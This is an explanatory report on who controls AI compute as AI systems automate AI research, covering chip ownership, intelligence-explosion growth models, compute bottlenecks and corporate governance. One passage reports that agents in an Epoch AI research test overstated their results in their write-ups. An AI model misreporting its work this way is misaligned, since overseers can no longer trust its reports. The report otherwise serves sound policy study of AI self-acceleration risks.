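# Who controls compute if AI research speeds itself up: the political question, the governance options and the objections

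## What compute is and how AI came to do AI research

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. Since 2025 the leading AI companies have handed a growing part of their own research to AI systems, which run on the same chips. A company with more compute can run more of these systems, so whoever decides how the chips are used influences how fast AI improves and in what direction. Proposals for putting that decision under some outside control range from audits of companies' chip use to international agreements that limit the chips.

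### What the chips do

An AI model is a large collection of numbers. Producing those numbers and applying them to a question both require an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations at once. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from chips for drawing images) are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and so does Amazon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* that a chip can cost as much as a new car and draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about the same as a microwave oven. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown.

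A frontier company, which develops models at or near the highest level of capability, has several competing uses for these chips. One is training, which produces the model. The chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's numbers, in runs that can last three months or more. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which are smaller runs that test an idea before the company commits a long training run to it. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that experiments and other research used more of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 than the final training runs did.

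Running a finished model is called inference. Most people encounter it as customers, when a chatbot answers them, and this use brings in much of AI companies' revenue. The companies' own staff also run models, and they now delegate so much work to them that this internal inference competes seriously with other uses for chips. Safety research, which aims to make AI less likely to cause harm, needs chips for its own experiments, training and inference. It draws on the same pool as capability research, which aims to make AI more capable. Some safety work also makes models more useful, so the two kinds of research overlap.

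The simplest unit of compute is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert each type into the equivalent number of one standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so 1,000 TPUv7s count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Running for a day, they supply 24,000 chip-hours, or about 55,200 H100-hours.

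That conversion is good enough for comparing companies, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) depends on both, as well as on raw arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown by a factor of 4.6, while its compute, counted in 8-bit operations, had grown by a factor of 2.6. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly the capacity for automated research is growing.

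### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI development needs data, algorithms, chips and skilled people to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the input policy can govern most effectively. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which is hard to keep from spreading because using it doesn't deplete it and copying it costs almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute that follow from this or from the current state of the industry.

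Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in one place and enough electricity to run them, and a building of that kind is difficult to hide. OpenAI's chips alone used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

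Compute is also excludable, meaning that an owner or a government can keep someone from using it. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, and a cloud company can close an account, but nobody can similarly withdraw an algorithm once it is public. People can still evade these controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

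People can measure compute, report it and check the report. Nobody has a comparable unit for the quality of an idea. But the amount of compute doesn't show what it is used for. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new model, Astra, because it had preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Total use in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed, so an inspector who could see only that total would have noticed almost nothing of this shift.

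The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of firms control the key steps and new entrants cannot easily replace them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most AI chips. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and is the chip's most expensive component. TSMC in turn depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. Huawei is a partial exception because American export controls cut it off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. It accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

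Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these properties of compute to see who is developing what, steer resources towards some kinds of AI rather than others, and enforce rules. They disagree among themselves about which of those uses would be wise.

### Who holds the world's compute

Ownership of chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most because of its TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which also develop rival models. The following estimates from Epoch AI cover compute used for research, training and inference combined.

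| Company | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent, which also rents some |
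| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The intervals are wide, and the top two could easily be in the reverse order. The numbers also go out of date quickly. New capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them, more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet nine months earlier.

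Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. The 72% is close to the five companies' 71% only by coincidence, because it is based on where chips are rather than who owns them, and American companies also build data centres abroad. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

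### How much AI research AI now does

AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. In 2023 the best models could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds. Today's best models can complete some that take an expert hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

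Anthropic has published the longest run of figures. The share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In March 2026, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

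For this report, who directs the work matters more than who writes the code. Chan and colleagues report that the share of R&D work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. About three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement in August.

Some of Anthropic's experiments suggest that the remaining human part of AI research lies in choosing problems and deciding how to score results. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This test suits the models because its goals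 and scoring are fixed. In a more open-ended project, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

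Models are improving more slowly at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest a better next step. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because the sample contains only human mistakes, the results show that models are improving, but not that their judgement is better than researchers'.

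OpenAI released its own measurements on 6 September 2026. By then, its agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the research staff worked. An hour of an agent's running time isn't necessarily equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

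According to the same release, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal over that period, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the agents caused. OpenAI adds that compute itself limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

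Google is less specific, saying that its staff use AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Because each company counts different things, we cannot tell from the figures which is furthest along. The companies agree that AI is doing more of the work and that people still choose the goals.

### The feedback loop

Automating other industries makes their products cheaper, but in AI research the products can also do the research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

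Automated research depends on compute because each automated researcher is a copy of a model running on chips. Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 copies, and the copies find a method that halves the computation each one needs. The same chips can then run 200,000. The copies may instead find a way to train a more skilful model, which improves the workforce without enlarging it. Either way, the company gains research capacity without buying more chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the compute of one frontier company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With research fully automated, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took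 seven decades to grow that much.

Earlier technologies had loops too, such as engineers using fast computers to design faster ones. But people still did most of the work in between, and their number grew slowly. The loop in AI would be tighter because AI systems could take over nearly all the steps. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a loop that causes a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration through better software alone, on existing chips. This has not happened, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for it, though newer systems are probably getting close.

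AI can also speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips and build more of them, but this route is much slower. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas a better chip needs a production line, and adding more chips may require a new factory, data centre and power supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production was already limiting the growth of compute and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS, 2026). An acceleration that lasted only months would therefore have to run largely on chips that companies already hold or have on order. How far it could go on those chips depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much computation it takes to test them.

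## Whether research by AI is limited by compute

If the stock of chips is fixed, the feedback loop could fade because the remaining ideas are harder to find, or because the AI researchers have to wait for chips to test them. Economists use a standard model to weigh a growing workforce against the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but it leaves out the wait for chips, which is the factor that matters most to anyone who wants to govern compute.

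### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the level of software, measured for example by how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the rate, unless more people work on it.

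The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. In the long run, each doubling of research labour, L, multiplies the level of software, A, by 2^r, so A doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire.

Full automation removes that restriction. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (r is above 1), the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the problems getting harder, and the growth rate falls.

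The table shows how many months successive doublings of A would take. The first row uses values that Chan and colleagues averaged from published estimates, and the other two use illustrative values. All three start from 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for how long training efficiency has recently taken to double through software alone.

| λ | β | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
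|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 36 |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. In the last, each takes 23% longer, so after five doublings software is 32 times as good but is improving at roughly a third of its original rate. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of progress.

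### What the estimates of r can support

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The whole 90% interval lies above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1, where the feedback loop would die out.

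Chan and colleagues used the averages to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

The speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. The average λ is 1.40, but economists normally cap λ at 1 because doubling the number of researchers should not more than double the rate of progress. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same raises the estimate from 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, but the estimate of timing is clearly less robust than the finding that progress accelerates.

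The data have larger problems. A measure based on papers in one subfield leaves out contributions from others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, uses a technique inspired by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume a constant rate. All the estimates come from years when compute grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the chips, or have been possible only because of them. The transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If Chan and colleagues are right, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than in the historical estimates. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

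The model may not apply to an automated workforce, which could grow by orders of magnitude, because economists have checked it against inputs that grow by a few percent a year. With unlimited researchers, the model predicts unlimited progress almost at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by 2.3, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. If compute counts for two thirds of the research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The estimate can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how one measures research and whether one counts compute as part of it.

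### Whether extra researchers can replace experiments

Researchers need chips to test whether a new training method works. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its chips for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much experimental compute as before. They might make up for this by choosing and designing their experiments better, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

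Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much buyers change the mix of two inputs when their relative prices change. With a σ of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce input limits output.

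The case in between, a σ of exactly 1, also weakens the feedback loop. Compute never completely blocks progress, but extra labour on its own counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third and conclude that their estimates of r should be divided by three, which brings all of them below 1.

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up software progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold.

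Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover parts of the period from 2014 to 2024. For each, they estimated wages, staff numbers, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff that gets the research done.

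Their first version treats compute as a plain quantity and gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the latest training run a company could carry out, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

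The same 27 observations can support both conclusions because the result depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If a useful experiment takes the same amount of compute every year, experiments became cheap and companies substituted them for labour. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest training run, experiments became more expensive, because the runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. In that case, the cost per experiment rose even faster than wages and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace them with labour.

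Whether compute limits research by AI therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues find reasons on both sides. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and might learn to do it better.

To escape the bottleneck, however, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Suppose they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run. They can then run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-off gain, and the number of experiments stops growing once the number of chips does. More efficient algorithms don't help either on Whitfill and Wu's assumptions, because they make the compute for experiments and for the frontier run go further in the same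 proportion.

The second estimate deserves more caution. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later contradicted the report, estimating that spending on research compute exceeded spending on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself distort σ unless the true ratio changed over time. In the second version, using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu accept that the result "could be badly wrong".

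The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. In a check that used a different calculation, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that researchers can replace compute should mention this check.

There is some further evidence that scale matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale and 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would bring no benefit until a company had the compute to exploit them, and progress on a fixed supply of chips would stall. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. If they couldn't get more chips, they would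 have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on the ones they had.

A direct experiment would be more informative than further analysis of the same records. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

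### Training time, data and hard tasks

Even with enough chips, research takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the length of one feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. In the standard model, every small improvement feeds back at once, and if r is above 1, progress becomes infinite by a definite date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if generation time has a minimum, however large the gain from each generation. Infinite progress by a given date would require infinitely many generations before it, so generations would have to shorten fast enough for all of them to fit.

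Nobody expects progress to become infinite, but the point also applies to forecasts of finite progress. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks, far less than a long training run. Either the improvements would have to come from something quicker than a new training run, or each run would have to deliver several doublings at once.

Some improvements are quicker to make. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, and companies can improve a finished model with shorter periods of further training. Ord doubts that the fastest improvements would achieve much on their own, because they change only a small part of what makes a model good at research. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from the research non-profit Forethought, answers the objection about training time by arguing that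 better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so they could continue to shorten both.

Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the work and the loops get shorter, then hold at a high but steady rate once the loops can get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. The middle stage could still be far faster than anything people have managed. His argument rules out growth that becomes infinitely fast, but it doesn't show that the fast growth before the limit would be safe.

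If the stock of chips were fixed, the progress that now comes from adding more chips would also stop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast as before just to maintain the recent overall pace.

Data may be a limit too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. Companies increasingly train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Computers can also check much of AI research, so AI might keep speeding up its own research while biologists wait for laboratory results.

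Finally, people may still have to do some of the work. If a tenth of a project still takes them as long as it does now, the whole project can go at most ten times faster, no matter how quickly AI completes the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency adds more copies of the AI systems, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The standard model mostly counts copies, but if a system can't choose a research direction, people will still have to choose it however many copies are added. The paper leaves limits on training and experimental compute for later research, so it doesn't show whether those limits would take effect first.

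### How strong the loop is now

The measurements from inside the companies show that AI is doing more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether this is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any more people or chips. In this loop, more research effort improves software, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. If the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates.

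For the first link, they use an r of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs, including compute, have each roughly tripled every year. For the second, they use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

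Recent gains have been smaller than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

This conclusion depends heavily on r being 1, though. If r were about 1.8, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The gain per point is probably also rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the company evidently thinks the work justifies the compute.

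AI agents have been less impressive in tests of how they use extra compute. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour held up much better, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed.

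Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could take a research project from an idea to a working method. It asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never encountered. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The two models had run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already encountered the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one.

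A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain these failures, because the agents had compute but lacked good enough ideas about how to use it. This fits Anthropic's finding that models are improving more slowly at judging what to try next than at carrying out well-defined work. However, the test was an early version and covered only one technique. The result shows a limit of particular models in 2026. A better model could remove that limit quite suddenly, and the supply of compute would then matter more than it does now.

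Researchers disagree about how far AI research would speed itself up. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from the leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies, who know more about the work but also have more reason to believe in such growth. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously, because most of the 182 people invited did not take part and some participants came through personal networks.

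Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best coding and research systems for their own use. In ten interviews, participants explained that chips serving customers can't do research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Participants in ten interviews also made the opposite argument, that companies can't hold back their best products because they need revenue and investors.

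### What follows for control over compute

If experiments have to grow with frontier training runs, compute limits research, and whoever controls compute controls the pace of research. A company with few chips would fall behind one with many, even if its automated researchers were much better. Governments could slow research by restricting new chips, because companies would need them to keep progressing at the same rate.

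If AI researchers can replace experiments, companies already have enough chips for AI research to speed itself up. A company in the first row of the table above would double the level of its software five times in 14 months without buying more chips. Rules that apply only to new chips would come too late to prevent this. A government could still exert control through the existing chips, but it would need some say over how companies use their compute as well as how much more they buy.

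Compute could also be a real limit but take effect late. In the example with a ceiling of about thirty times the old pace, scarce chips eventually hold back research, but by then a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about twelve days. A government that had counted on the shortage to give it time would have very little.

The companies have better data that could narrow these possibilities. The most useful figures would show how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has grown. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

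## The argument that control over compute becomes a central political question

Someone has to decide how scarce chips are used, whether the scarcity slows automated research from the start, later on or hardly at all. Companies routinely make such decisions about their own equipment, and outsiders usually have no claim to a say in them. The argument that this decision is different has four premises: compute can be turned into research labour, a few executives decide how to use it, a lead in automated research can grow before anyone else responds, and the results affect people who had no say. There is good evidence that few people control the leading companies' compute. Whether a lead would grow that way is much less certain, and the more alarming conclusions mostly depend on that premise.

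### Compute turns into research labour

The estimate that one frontier company's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers comes from a simple division. Chan and colleagues start with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, which is about 10 trillion. They then need the number of tokens in a day of a researcher's work. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So

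10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

or 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their "at least millions" is the bottom of that range.

The calculation assumes expert-level AI systems that take no more compute to run than today's models. No company has such systems yet. The calculation also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the part that serves customers. If the company used a tenth of that compute for research, the low estimate would fall to 200,000, which is still far more than the number of people any frontier company employs.

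A more serious objection is that generating a day's worth of tokens is not the same as doing a day's research. The tasks in the test were set in advance, but much of a researcher's value lies in choosing the task. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 7 million "digital workers" applied only to tasks that models can already do. Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. They reply that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so more and faster researchers should speed it up. That is plausible, but adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it. A company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would lose people it depends on, but if it had ten times as many, they might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

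Twenty million is therefore better read as the size of a possible workforce than as a forecast of how much research it would do. Even so, a workforce like that would change what a company needs to assemble a research effort. A company that wants a million human researchers has to recruit and retain them, and they may refuse to work on something they think is wrong. If AI could replace them, the company would instead need chips, electricity and a good enough model.

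### A few executives decide how to use it

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Anthropic had to disclose much about its finances when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It had spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third was estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

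OpenAI's compute in 2024 followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and research and development as a whole to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million. Roughly two thirds of all the compute therefore went to experiments, generating data and other research that never appeared directly in a product. The documents included projections for the last months of 2024. They also probably left out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so the share for customers was likely somewhat higher.

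The public sees the finished models but not most of the choices about what to investigate, how much to automate and how many chips to use for making models safer.

At Anthropic, a small group will keep the final say over who runs the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters and belong to a company that the seven co-founders own. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to a passage that Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily, hold shares with no votes. The public's votes determine how the founders' share is voted only if a majority of the founders can't agree. Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies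 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share.

Anthropic also has an unusual internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a Washington security think tank. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A board can also replace a chief executive who uses compute badly, but it doesn't normally divide chips between projects.

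Investors have less financial power over Anthropic than they did. This weakens one possible defence of the present arrangement, which is that executives have to please the people who pay, whatever votes those people hold. In the first half of 2025, the company's revenue covered half of its compute bill. A year later, revenue was 1.8 times the bill. Anthropic also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, only about $10 billion less than it had ever raised, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Investors who disliked its research plans could sell their shares or refuse to invest more, but the research would not run short of money for a long time.

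Customers have more leverage over Anthropic. They can leave at any time while its obligations to pay for compute remain, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts at least $542 billion in commitments to future compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, apparently because the two count different contracts. If demand fell sharply, Anthropic would have to make cuts.

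Anthropic's compute suppliers may have the strongest hold over it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, and according to the filing, they could put their own need for compute first. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres more directly to reduce its dependence on these suppliers.

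These commercial pressures limit how much compute Anthropic can afford far more than they limit how the company uses it. They also give influence to other large technology companies rather than to the public. They may favour faster automation. Mowshowitz reads the filing as stating that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Customers who want better models and investors who want growth have little reason to object to faster automation.

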